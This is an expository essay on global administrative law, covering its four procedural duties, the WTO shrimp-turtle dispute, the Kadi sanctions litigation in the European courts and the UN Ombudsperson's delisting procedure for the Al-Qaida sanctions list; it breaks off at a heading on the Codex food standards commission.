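# Global administrative law as a way of holding international bodies accountable

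## What global administrative law is and what it asks of an international body

Global administrative law (GAL) is a set of principles and mechanisms for holding bodies that regulate across borders accountable for their rules and decisions. The name also covers the scholarly programme that studies and promotes them, which a group at New York University School of Law began in the early 2000s and set out at length in 2005. Its starting point is that much of what diplomats call global governance is administration, in which officials set standards, grant and refuse permits, and put names on lists. Members of the programme hold that administrators beyond the state should work under something similar to the administrative law that applies within it, and that they owe the people they affect transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review. Lawyers still argue over whether GAL is law in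 the strict sense, and some critics think it does more to make regulators look good than to restrain them.

### Administrative law at home, and the gap abroad

When an American agency wants to make a rule, it publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and issues the final text with an explanation that responds to the serious objections, a process called notice and comment. For formal decisions about a particular person or firm, the agency holds a hearing that resembles a trial. In both cases, as Stewart explains in *U.S. Administrative Law* (2005), the agency compiles a record, which is the only permitted basis for the decision and for any later challenge to it. A person with standing, meaning the right to bring a complaint, can then go to court. The judges check whether the agency followed the required procedure, had evidence for its factual findings, stayed within its statute and the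 constitution, and avoided using its discretion in an "arbitrary, capricious" way. They leave the choice of policy to the agency but require it to justify that choice.

Stewart distinguishes two purposes of these procedures. The older one is to stop officials from coercing a private person without legal authority. The newer one developed in the later twentieth century, when judges began to insist that agencies listen to the wider public as well as to the firms they regulate. Statutes often leave an agency so much discretion that elections control it only loosely, so procedure gives the public another form of representation. Both purposes also apply at the global level. A man whose bank account an international committee has frozen needs protection from unauthorized coercion, while a country of small farmers facing a new food standard needs representation.

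Few courts outside the United States supervise public comment as closely as American courts do, and some countries rely more on parliamentary control or on experts. Still, Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues (2005) find in *Global Governance as Administration* that national systems share a common core of notice and consultation, reasons that meet basic standards of fairness and rationality, and review, often by a court.

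Accountability becomes harder when decisions move from national to international bodies. The Basel Committee, a network of central bankers, agreed on new capital requirements for banks, and its members then applied them at home through powers they already had, without a treaty or new statute. A national court might well examine the resulting domestic rule, but the bankers had already settled its content in negotiations where domestic procedure did not apply. Stewart notes that the international decision often matters far more to the outcome than the domestic step that follows. Treaty bodies raise a similar difficulty, because a parliament ratifies the treaty but never votes on the rules that committees later adopt under it.

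Such secrecy is useful because negotiations among many governments are already hard, and an interest group that learns of a proposed concession can mobilise to block it. But it also helps well-organised industries, which can afford to follow the talks, and lets officials obtain abroad what they could not have obtained from their own legislature. Stewart observes that Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, attacked the World Trade Organization (WTO) in virtually the same terms he had used against the Federal Trade Commission thirty-five years earlier. However, Congress oversaw the American agencies of the 1960s, and courts could review their decisions. A global regulator is much further removed from any elected legislature, and in most cases no court reviews its work.

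### The 2005 article

*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005), the programme's founding statement, defines the field as the "mechanisms, principles, practices, and supporting social understandings" that affect the accountability of global administrative bodies. It singles out those that hold such bodies to adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and those that provide effective review. Legality requires a body to act within the powers and rules it was given. It belongs with review because reviewers mainly test for it.

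The definition is broad and deliberately includes social understandings and practices that no court would enforce. But it is limited to administrative action, which includes rulemaking, decisions on individual cases and other regulatory decisions. It excludes treaty-making and the simple settlement of disputes between parties, as well as the substance of the rules. For example, GAL covers the procedure for setting a limit on pesticide residue in tomatoes, but not how much residue is safe.

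In 1882 the German scholar Lorenz von Stein was already describing international public health work in administrative terms, and by the early twentieth century other writers were doing the same for the international unions that ran postal services and telecommunications. After 1945 this idea dropped out of most textbooks on international law. The term "international administrative law" survived, but it referred mainly to the law on employment disputes of international civil servants. "The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" (2005) returns to the older, wider idea and applies it to five types of global administrative body.

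| Type | How it works | Examples given in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | States create it by treaty or executive agreement | The UN Security Council and its committees; the UN refugee agency when it decides who is a refugee |
| Network of officials | National regulators coordinate informally, without a binding procedure | The Basel Committee |
| Distributed administration | National agencies carry out an international scheme, or decide matters of concern abroad | Environmental agencies applying agreements on biodiversity or greenhouse gases |
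| Public-private hybrid | Governments and private participants share the work | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards; ICANN, which manages internet addresses |
| Private regulator | A private body writes rules on which others come to depend | The International Organization for Standardization, with over 13,000 standards; the World Anti-Doping Agency |

Distributed administration is the least obvious entry. Under it, an official in a national ministry, on a national salary and under national law, can also be part of a global administration. Most international schemes have few officials of their own and would do very little without these national ones. Private regulators are the most tentative entry. National law usually treats a private standard-setter as a club, free to run itself as it likes. Some of these bodies are included because, with so few public institutions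 at the global level, they often hold more power there than they would nationally.

All five types operate in what Kingsbury and colleagues call a "global administrative space", where states, firms, individuals and campaign groups deal with regulators at several levels at once. They argue that some global bodies are too independent in practice to count as mere agents of states, and that states no longer have much real choice over how to implement these bodies' decisions, even though they are formally free to choose. They therefore reject the classical view that there is no accountability problem because international bodies answer to their member states and each government answers to its voters and courts. They also reject the belief among national administrative lawyers that accountability can always be secured by applying domestic procedure to the last, domestic step. They prefer "global"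 to "international" because "international" would suggest law made between states, and much of this practice comes from elsewhere.

The article distinguishes three reasons why a global body should accept any of these duties, and the choice among them determines whom a procedure is meant to serve.

One ground for global administrative law is control within a regime. An organisation's central officials, or the states that founded it, want to be sure that officials further from the centre follow their instructions, and reviewing the legality of those officials' actions is the natural way to check. This ground takes the existing order as given and does not require agreement about human rights or democracy, so it can work even among governments that agree on little else.

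Protecting rights requires more. An official who interferes with a person's rights owes that person a hearing beforehand, specific reasons and independent review, whether the official works for a ministry or for the United Nations. The same argument applies to the rights of states, which need protection against an organisation that exceeds its powers and against each other's regulators. Governments without a liberal tradition may object to these protections for individuals, especially when someone proposes to apply them to their own administrations.

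Democracy is the most ambitious ground for global administrative law and currently the weakest. National administrative law serves democracy by holding agencies to the statutes of an elected parliament and by letting the public take part in rulemaking. There is no world parliament, so procedure alone would have to make global administration democratic. Kingsbury and colleagues concede that nobody has a convincing theory of how it could, or even of who the relevant public would be. They tentatively advise setting the question aside for now and pursuing more modest aims. That seems sensible, but it means that a body can't claim a democratic mandate just because it consults widely, as they themselves have said.

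Whether the World Bank's Inspection Panel is adequate depends on the purpose of global administrative law. People affected by a Bank project can complain to the panel that staff broke the Bank's own policies. The panel can report and make recommendations, but it cannot halt or alter the project. If the purpose is control, that is perhaps enough, because the Bank's board learns what its managers have been doing and can act on it. If the purpose is to protect the complainants' rights, the panel does so only partly, because a project can continue even after the panel finds a breach.

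### The four duties

Each of the four duties has weaker and stronger forms, so a body can truthfully claim to fulfil all four while fulfilling only the weaker form of each.

In the weak form of transparency, an international body decides for itself what to publish and can stop publishing if it chooses. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO all widened access to their internal documents after years of criticism, and the Basel Committee put a great deal of material on its website. In the strong form, outsiders have a legal right to documents, as Americans have under the Freedom of Information Act. The nearest global equivalent that Kingsbury and colleagues cite is the Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty on environmental information, participation and access to justice. Its provisions on public access cover international organisations as well as states.

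Participation means a chance to be heard before a body decides about a particular person or state, and notice and comment, or something similar, when it writes a general rule. The weak versions include observer seats, invitations to selected groups, and comment through one's own government. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let even non-member governments comment before it placed them on its list of uncooperative jurisdictions. This gave a real opportunity to governments, but not to the banks and customers who would feel the effects. In the strong version, anyone affected may see the draft or the case against them and reply before the decision, and the body has to take the reply into account.

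Outside courts and tribunals, the duty to give reasons was the least developed of the four duties in 2005. In its weakest form, a body records some justification internally, and the person concerned never sees it. In its strongest form, the body gives the person affected a written decision that answers the main arguments. The world anti-doping rules already required such a decision for any measure against an athlete. Kingsbury and colleagues found no settled practice of giving reasons for general rules, but the Basel Committee was an exception. It posted drafts of its new capital rules, invited comments, and explained its revisions.

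Review is the examination of a decision by someone other than its maker, with the power to criticise, suspend or annul it. Supervision by a superior in the same organisation hardly qualifies, and in 2005 the UN refugee agency accepted nothing stronger. The World Bank's Inspection Panel provides stronger review because it is independent, but it has no power to stop anything. The strongest form is review by a tribunal that can annul the decision, such as the Court of Arbitration for Sport in doping cases.

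The duties depend on one another. People cannot comment usefully on a draft they have not seen, and a reviewer can do little with a decision that came without reasons. Without review, the other three duties would be good habits rather than obligations. An agency that expects a judge to read its reasons writes them with more care. Most global regimes lack a judiciary, which Stewart calls the "vital cockpit" of the American system.

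### Shrimp and sea turtles

The WTO did have a strong reviewer in its Appellate Body, the tribunal that then heard appeals in trade disputes. In 1998 it decided the best-known case in GAL, a dispute over shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers also catch and drown sea turtles, and since the late 1980s the United States had required its own boats to fit turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape from the net. In 1989 Congress added an import ban, known as Section 609, on shrimp caught with commercial gear that could harm turtles, unless the State Department had certified the country it came from. A country could be certified if its waters or fishing methods posed no threat to turtles, or if it ran a protection programme comparable to the American one.

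At first the ban covered only fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued, and in December 1995 an American trade court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by the following May, which gave all other countries four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought a complaint, and India told the Appellate Body that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.

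The WTO Appellate Body's report *United States* (1998) describes how the US handled countries' applications, based largely on what American officials said at the hearing. Staff of the State Department's Office of Marine Conservation and the National Marine Fisheries Service made their own inquiries, which generally included a visit when the applicant relied on its protection programme. They gave the applicant no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer arguments against it, and they wrote no reasoned decision, whether they accepted or refused. They published the names of successful countries in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. A country that had failed found out by not seeing its name there, and it had no procedure for review or appeal. Officials had turned down Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia, among others, in this way.

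This process failed nearly all of the four duties. The Appellate Body called it "singularly informal and casual" and held that countries whose applications failed had been denied basic fairness and due process. It also objected that American officials in practice required a programme essentially the same as their own, without asking whether it suited local conditions, and turned away shrimp caught with proper excluder devices if the boat had been fishing in the waters of an uncertified country. It further criticised the United States for negotiating seriously on turtle protection with its neighbours in the Americas but hardly at all with the four complainants.

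The Appellate Body reached these findings rather indirectly, which affects what the case can prove. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a state to restrict trade to conserve natural resources, provided that it does not apply the measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries. The Appellate Body accepted that saving turtles was a legitimate aim, but it read the word "arbitrary" as imposing procedural requirements. It supported this reading with another article of the agreement, which requires governments to administer their trade laws fairly and to provide for review in customs matters. It said that American practice was contrary to "the spirit, if not the letter" of that article. The WTO's members had never written down a general duty on regulators to hear foreign applicants and give them reasons. The Appellate Body inferred one from a ban on arbitrariness,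 in a case where a state was claiming an exception to its ordinary obligations.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it applied it. Guidelines issued in 1999 allowed a country to seek certification without requiring excluder devices if it could show that its own programme protected turtles comparably well. They also required the State Department to take full account of differences in fishing conditions. American diplomats opened negotiations on turtle conservation with countries in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia thought this insufficient and went back to the WTO. It argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement, not just negotiate one, and that the new guidelines still ignored conditions in Malaysian waters, where fish trawlers rather than shrimp trawlers caught the turtles, according to the second appeal report, the WTO's *United States* (2001). A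 WTO panel ruled against Malaysia, holding that the ban was justified for as long as the United States kept up serious good-faith efforts to reach a multilateral agreement. The Appellate Body upheld that ruling (Pruzin, 2001).

The case had a limited effect. After five years of litigation the import ban was still in force, and exporters in an uncertified country still could not sell the United States shrimp trawled with gear that endangered turtles. None of Malaysia's grounds of appeal in 2001 concerned hearings, written reasons or a right of appeal; that second round of litigation was about diplomacy and flexibility. The right to a hearing that the Appellate Body recognised in 1998 belonged to governments, so a trawler owner in Kerala could be heard only so far as the Indian government chose to speak for him. But US officials who had treated foreign governments as outsiders to a domestic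 process now had to defend that process before a tribunal where those governments could bring complaints.

More important for the rest of the subject, the duties in *Shrimp-Turtle* bound an American agency, not the WTO. In the terms of 2005, this was distributed administration under global discipline, because an international tribunal told a national office how to treat foreigners. The case offers very little guidance on how the WTO should treat anyone. The one step in that direction came on a side issue, when the WTO tribunal reversed a finding that panels could not accept unrequested submissions from non-governmental organisations. This is a fairly weak form of participation, since panels may leave such submissions unread. An international body can thus review other people's procedures strictly while owing little under its own. Proponents of GAL who cite the case as a model for international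 organisations are relying on a decision about a national agency's duties.

### Two neighbouring schools

Sabino Cassese, the Italian administrative lawyer around whom a second school formed, is especially interested in global rules that discipline national offices. According to Kingsbury and colleagues' summary, his contribution to their 2005 collection traced how trade agreements and the committees under them press national administrations to notify others of draft rules, recognise equivalent foreign standards, and avoid delay and arbitrary treatment. Many of these norms are not formally binding within the national legal order, but governments that want the benefits of trade have good reason to follow them. Cassese's school differs from the New York school mainly in emphasis, and the two groups have published together. Armin von Bogdandy and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in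 Heidelberg disagree more fundamentally. They write about "international public authority", meaning power to determine what others do, or to narrow their freedom, based on a competence conferred by states or other public institutions. Using non-binding instruments such as rankings can count as exercising this authority. Private regulators without such a public basis mostly fall outside the definition, and public international law governs the rest, beginning with an organisation's founding treaty. The Heidelberg approach explains more clearly what makes these duties binding, but because it requires a public basis, it is less useful against powerful private bodies, which present some of the hardest cases.

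### How the duties spread, and where they do harm

No legislature enacted the four duties for global bodies, and no treaty imposes them generally. In *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, Kingsbury (2020) attributes their spread to global regulators' dependence on others. A global regulator can rarely enforce its own decisions, so it needs a court to uphold them, a national agency to apply them or a firm to comply with them. Each of these can first ask how the regulator reached its decision.

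Courts are the most visible of the gatekeepers. International sports bodies had to persuade national judges that their doping procedures met standards of due process before the judges would recognise the bans. In 2000 the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina held that it could review certain acts of the High Representative, the international official who oversaw the peace settlement there, when he was in effect acting as a domestic authority. European litigation over the Security Council's sanctions list, above all the *Kadi* case, put the same kind of pressure on the most powerful international body. Other regulators can apply this pressure less visibly, by giving weight to a standard-setter's procedures when they decide whether to recognise its standards. Firms do the same for their reputation, or to become credible partners for other firms.

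Some bodies adopt the duties without any such threat. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, opened up parts of its work after its draft treaty on investment collapsed in the late 1990s amid public opposition. Regulators founded by campaign groups from Europe and North America tended to copy procedures that had served those groups well at home. A right to be consulted is most useful to those who can pay someone to exercise it, and some promoters of these duties were pursuing their own interests. According to Kingsbury, pharmaceutical companies successfully pressed for extensive procedural rules in the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, and again in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, to strengthen protection for their products and constrain governments and competitors.

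Dependence can spread GAL only to bodies that rely on somebody able and willing to refuse cooperation. Kingsbury and colleagues report a hypothesis of the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti that powerful states resist these mechanisms unless they expect to gain from them. If he is right, the duties will tend to be weakest where power is most concentrated. The political climate has also become less favourable. The years from about 1990 to 2015 favoured GAL, with many new institutions and a strong North Atlantic influence over them. Since then, in Kingsbury's account, suspicion of "global governance" has become common and few national politicians will defend it. Institutions that adopted the procedures have often kept them, but others are under less pressure to follow, although Kingsbury expects more demand for GAL in parts of private regulation.

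Kingsbury does not think every body should have all four duties in full. He mainly distinguishes, as game theorists do, between coordination and cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, such as setting the dimensions of shipping containers, everyone gains from a common standard and nobody gains by departing from it. Formal hearings and appeals would add cost and delay there for little benefit, provided that the choice of standard does not redistribute much money or harm outsiders. In a cooperation problem, each participant would do better by leaving the burden to others, and the rules create losers as well as winners. The need for the duties may be far greater there, as it is in any programme that may impose serious deprivations on individuals or groups. A single organisation can deal with both kinds of problem. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents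 dealers in financial derivatives, mostly writes technical standards for its own market, but some of its work imposes large costs on non-members.

These duties can do damage even where they are needed. Groups in Europe that once favoured public consultation have come to suspect that in trade and market regulation it gives businesses an opening to lobby, and people connected with developing countries have long complained that their organisations lack the money and staff to take part on equal terms. Openness can also make negotiators less willing to compromise. The sharpest conflict arises in security and in programmes against illicit activity, where publicity may defeat the purpose of the rule. If a committee announces whose assets it plans to freeze, for example, the owner has time to move them. This is a good argument for secrecy before the freeze, but a much weaker one for withholding reasons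 and review afterwards, when the owner can no longer move the assets.

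## The Security Council's sanctions list: winning a right of review

The UN Security Council began freezing the assets of named individuals in 2000, and at first it gave them no notice, no reasons and no way to appeal. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 ranks that obligation above those under any other treaty. Few global administrative bodies can do as much harm to one person. The Council has since accepted a form of review for one of its lists, largely because the European Court of Justice stopped accepting its claims about listed people without checking them.

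### A list with no way off it

Governments turned to sanctions on individuals for humanitarian reasons. In the 1990s the Council imposed sanctions on whole countries, and those on Iraq harmed ordinary people so much that Switzerland, Germany and Sweden hosted rounds of talks on how to target sanctions more narrowly. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, report that the Swiss talks of 1998 and 1999 included no formal discussion of the rights of the people who would be sanctioned. They quote a senior UN official as saying that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials assumed that the targets would be politicians and others close to power.

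In October 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1267 against the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. The resolution put a committee of diplomats from all fifteen Council members in charge of the sanctions. The Taliban leader Mullah Omar became the first individual on the list in April 2000, and that December the Council added bin Laden and Al-Qaida. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the committee listed many people suspected of helping or financing terrorism, most of whom had never held public office.

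A government proposed a name to the Security Council's sanctions committee, and if no other member objected, the name went on the list. Every state then had to freeze the person's funds and refuse them entry. The committee did not hear the person first or publish reasons. Removing a name also required every member to agree, so a committee member that had proposed someone could keep that person listed indefinitely.

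### Kadi in the European courts

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001. The European Union (EU) carried out the Security Council's sanctions through a regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state, and copied his name into the regulation's annex. No court has jurisdiction over a claim against the Security Council, so Kadi challenged the regulation instead. He asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul it, arguing that nobody had heard him, that he had lost the use of his property and that no court had examined the case against him.

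Kadi lost in 2005. The judges reasoned that Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter bound the member states, and in effect the EU too. Because the EU regulation reproduced the UN list and left the EU no discretion, they reasoned that reviewing it would mean indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision, which they had no power to do. They made an exception for *jus cogens*, the norms of international law so fundamental that no state or international body may depart from them, and thought they could test even a Council resolution against those. They found no breach, since the freeze was temporary in principle, the Council had by then allowed exemptions for food, rent and similar expenses, and Kadi could ask a government to take up his case. In one respect this was the bolder of the European judgments, because the judges claimed a power to examine the Council's own acts, although they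 set a standard that very little would ever fail.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed the decision in September 2008. It started instead from the EU treaties, which it treated as a constitution under which every EU measure must respect fundamental rights and no international agreement can remove that guarantee. It was therefore reviewing an EU regulation under EU law, not the resolution itself, and annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's authority in international law. The court added that the Charter leaves states free to choose how they put resolutions into effect.

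On the merits, the court accepted that the EU need not warn people before freezing their assets, since a warning would let them move the money. But the EU had not told Kadi the reasons afterwards, so he could not answer them and no judge could check them. The court found that the EU had breached his right to defend himself and his right to judicial review. It had also breached his right to property, because he had no chance to put his case. The court kept the regulation in force against him for three months so that the EU could correct the faults.

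The court's distinction between the regulation and the resolution is legally sound, but it did little to reassure the Council, because a European state that obeyed the court would have stopped carrying out a binding Council decision. Biersteker and van den Herik describe the result as a legitimacy crisis, in which officials feared that Europe would set a precedent and that the rest of the world would treat the Council's sanctions as less than mandatory. The Council depends entirely on national and regional authorities to freeze assets, and Kingsbury regards this dependence as the main route by which procedural duties spread.

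Kadi's victory in 2008 made little practical difference to him. The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to him, took his comments and put him back on the EU list before the three months had passed. He sued again, and in September 2010 the lower court, now called the General Court, annulled the second listing. It held that judges had to examine the evidence as well as the procedure, and that the EU had observed his rights only superficially, because the allegations were vague and nobody had shown him any evidence. Nor was it persuaded that the UN's changes in the meantime, including the appointment of an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, amounted to judicial protection, since a single committee member could still prevent a removal.

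The Commission appealed, and an annulment of this kind takes effect only when any appeal has failed, so Kadi's European accounts stayed frozen even though he had now won twice. The freeze ended because the UN committee took him off its list in October 2012, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013, when Kadi no longer needed the judgment, but it set out what a lawful listing requires. The authority must give the person a statement of reasons and consider the reply, and at least one of the reasons must be detailed, specific and backed by evidence. Unlike the General Court, it held that withholding the evidence does not in itself violate the person's rights, provided that the reasons are clear enough to answer. If the person disputes the reasons in court, however, the authority must substantiate them, and judges may examine secret material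 themselves. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, but none was backed by evidence. The EU could hardly have produced any, because it had acted on a summary from a committee that had not shown it the underlying file.

### What the Council conceded

The committee had no procedure for removing names when it made its first listings. In 2002 it introduced one that ran entirely through governments. A listed person could ask their state of citizenship or residence to approach the state that had proposed the listing. If the two states agreed, they could ask the committee to reconsider the case. This was useless to anyone whose own government was indifferent or hostile, as the government of a suspected terrorist often is.

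Criticism had also been growing outside the courts. Sweden's round of talks had touched on the problem after the committee listed several Swedish citizens of Somali origin. In 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called for fair and clear procedures, and from 2005 a group of mostly European states pressed the Council to adopt them. In December 2006, while Kadi's first appeal was pending, the Council created a "focal point" in the UN Secretariat for removal requests. People could now write to it directly, but it did little more than forward their requests to the committee concerned and gave no opinion on their merits.

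In June 2008, a few months before the Court of Justice ruled, the Council told the committee to publish a summary of its reasons for every name on the list. The UN also began notifying governments of new names. Under rules that the Charity & Security Network reproduces, it has three working days after a listing to inform the states where the person lives and holds citizenship. The person learns of the listing only if one of those governments passes the news on.

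The Security Council then created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009. The Ombudsperson, appointed by the Secretary-General, can meet people who petition for removal from the list, ask governments for information and write an independent report. But at first the committee could ignore the report, and removal still needed every member's consent, a weakness the General Court identified in September 2010.

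In June 2011, after Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, had proposed changes to how the committee decided, the Council reversed the committee's voting rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name on. A member that fails to persuade the other fourteen can ask for the case to go to the full Council, where the ordinary voting rules and the veto apply. A permanent member could therefore still block a removal, but only by taking the case out of the closed committee. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation, and Biersteker and van den Herik report that its members have never used their power to reject one.

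The Ombudsperson has considerably more influence than the World Bank's Inspection Panel, although both formally only make recommendations. When the Ombudsperson recommends taking someone off the list, that person is removed unless the whole committee objects. The Bank can let a project continue simply by not acting on the panel's report.

### An Ombudsperson case from start to finish

Anyone on the list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida or Islamic State may send the Ombudsperson a petition. The rules on its form are loose, and petitioners don't need a lawyer, although they had one in 64 of the 112 cases accepted by March 2025. Anyone who has petitioned before must provide new information. The two cases below, one successful and one not, come from the annex to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024).

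| Stage | Time limit | Yassine Chekkouri (removed) | Case 106 (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition goes to the committee | None | 23 June 2023 | 26 May 2023 |
| Information gathering ends | Four months, with up to two more | 23 December 2023 | 26 November 2023 |
| Dialogue ends and the report goes to the committee | Two months, with up to two more | 23 April 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| Ombudsperson presents the report | Depends partly on translation | 21 June 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
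| Committee decides | 60 days to reject a removal | 23 August 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
| Petitioner receives the decision and an edited report | None | 6 September 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

During the first stage, the Ombudsperson writes to request facts and documents from the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's own state, the members of the committee and the committee's team of expert monitors. The Ombudsperson can shorten this stage if the proposing state does not oppose removal. Some governments send detailed evidence, while others only state a position. In the two cases completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply.

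The dialogue stage is the closest thing to a hearing. The Ombudsperson normally travels to meet the petitioner, puts the allegations to them and judges how credible the replies are. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with the arguments on both sides and a recommendation. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, and may disagree with a national court that has considered the same facts, because the court was probably answering a different question under a different standard.

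Because the Ombudsperson focuses on the present, she or he does not review the original decision to list someone and makes no assumption about what the committee knew at the time. A person who was never involved with Al-Qaida can leave the list by the same route, and with the same result, as one who broke with it ten years ago. The drawback for petitioners is that neither obtains a finding that the committee made a mistake.

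At the last stage, under the 2011 rule, petitioners come off the list unless the committee's members unite against them before the time runs out, so nobody has to vote for their removal. The committee refused case 106 on the day it heard the Ombudsperson's presentation. Chekkouri waited 63 days after the presentation in his case, and Lionel Dumont, whom the committee removed in February 2025, waited exactly 60.

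### The record

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole procedure, granting 72 (69 per cent) and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. Another four people came off before their cases had finished.

Petitioners succeeded more often in the early years. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2013) counted 34 completed cases by July of that year, with only two refusals and one withdrawal. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported that 62 of 84 petitions had been granted, which means that just 10 of the next 21 succeeded. The decline may simply reflect the order in which people applied. The committee added names in a hurry after September 2001, and people with the weakest cases against them had good reason to petition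 first. The success rate is also weak evidence of how much of the whole list is wrong, since people who expect to fail are less likely to petition.

Few people apply. The office accepted 112 petitions in about fifteen years, and received no new ones between late March and late September 2024. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, thought many listed people had never heard of the procedure, and he spent part of that summer giving talks about it in South-East Asia.

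### Secret reports and a consultant's contract

Petitioners used to receive only a summary of the report that decided their case. In June 2024, when the Council renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate for three years, it gave all petitioners, successful or not, the report itself with sensitive passages removed. Malanjum called this a nearly complete overview, and the change is the most important gain for petitioners in recent years. But they receive the report only after the committee has decided. Until then, they depend on the Ombudsperson to tell them enough about the allegations to reply.

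Some of the evidence remains unavailable to the Ombudsperson. The office has 22 standing agreements or arrangements under which governments may show it classified material, and a government without one can choose what to send, if anything. The public sees even less than the petitioner, because the reports stay confidential and the office never names a petitioner who has lost. Malanjum was willing to publish edited reports on people who had come off the list, but he worried, with reason, that governments would stop sharing information with him if they expected it to be published. Keeping the reports confidential also prevents outsiders from comparing one Ombudsperson's reasoning with another's or checking that similar cases have similar outcomes.

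Ombudspersons have long complained that their office lacks independence. The Council forbids the Ombudsperson to take instructions from any government, but the UN Secretariat controls the office's money and staff posts and the Ombudsperson's contract. In September 2024 Malanjum wrote that he could increasingly manage his own staff but that "full autonomy has not been achieved". There was no deputy to protect the staff when the Ombudsperson's post was empty. The post had been empty before, and a legal officer sent the Council the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2018), which covered August 2017 to February 2018.

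Six months later Malanjum had resigned, with effect from October 2025. His report on that period gave no reason, but it described an office in difficulty. The UN was so short of cash that the Secretariat could not at first pay for his trip to interview a petitioner and a character witness. He cancelled the meetings and asked the committee for two extra months, though he eventually made the trip. Late translations were also delaying decisions. He worked on a consultant's contract whose renewal depended on the budget, and it had become less secure. Lawyers would worry about a judge whose job was this insecure, even if no government had ever tried to influence a case. Malanjum evidently saw a danger, because he reminded states not to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome.

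### The other lists

The Council runs many other sanctions lists, for armed conflicts, arms embargoes and nuclear programmes, and the Ombudsperson has no authority over any of them. Those lists contain more than half of the people and organisations under UN sanctions. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the Council confined the office to the terrorism list partly because nearly all the lawsuits came from there, and partly because it did not want removals to complicate negotiations in other conflicts. The second reason has some force, because removing a militia leader from a list can be something to bargain with in peace talks, and mediators may not want an independent official to control the timing. But it does not justify denying independent review to someone whom the committee has confused with another person.

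The difference between the terrorism list and the others shows in the reasons the committees publish. EJIL: Talk!'s *Sanctions Under Scrutiny* examined the summaries issued since 2020 for seven of the other lists and found many that gave no dates, places or specific incidents. Five of the seven summaries for Yemen relied on press reports. In one of these, the committee supported its claim that a man had an "active military role" in October 2022 with a single article from March 2021. Another cited a confidential statement that the listed man was not allowed to see. The author attributes the contrast to litigation, which had forced higher standards on the terrorism list but had mostly not affected the others.

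Lawsuits over the other lists have since become more common. The United Nations University has reported cases concerning the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In one brought by Aisha Qaddafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, EU judges held that authorities could not keep a listing in force on outdated information. By April 2022, most of the Council members who met informally to discuss the problem wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list. That October, the Council said in its new sanctions resolution on Haiti that it intended to consider letting people on that list use the Ombudsperson's office. When it renewed the sanctions a year later, it referred instead to improving procedures through the old focal point.

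In July 2024, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2744, drafted by Malta and the United States. It gave people on the other sanctions lists roughly what those on the terrorism list had gained in 2009. The new focal point can speak to petitioners and collect information from several sources, much as the Ombudsperson does, and petitioners must receive the reason for the decision in their case. However, the sanctions committees still decide on removals, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures* reported.

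### Whether the Council would have accepted more

Supporters of the Ombudsperson can reasonably say that no stronger arrangement was available. The permanent members were unlikely to let a tribunal annul their decisions on international security, and the Charter gave nobody the power to force them to. The 2011 rule avoided that confrontation. The committee kept the formal power to make the final decision, but it has never used that power against a petitioner because its members would have to be unanimous. Biersteker and van den Herik include a binding decision among the core elements of a fair removal procedure, and in practice petitioners have had something very close to this. The retreat over Haiti suggests that even this arrangement was close to the most the Council would accept.

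The limit on what the Council would accept moved several times in a decade. In 2002 it would accept only an approach through governments, and by 2011 it had accepted an independent investigator whose advice it could hardly refuse. The dates of these changes closely match those of the litigation. The campaign by friendly governments also helped, and it gave the Council reforms to adopt once it felt it had to act. If the Court of Justice had followed the lower court's reasoning in 2008, it is hard to see why the permanent members would have gone beyond the focal point.

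Caution on the Ombudsperson's part could also explain why no recommendation has been rejected. A powerful member could take a case to the Council, and the office might not survive the dispute, so an Ombudsperson has a reason to be careful about which removals to recommend. Because the reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether such caution has ever affected a recommendation. The European judges were in a safer position because they had secure posts, the Council could not cut their travel budget, and they published their reasons.

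## The Codex food standards commission: open procedure and unequal participation

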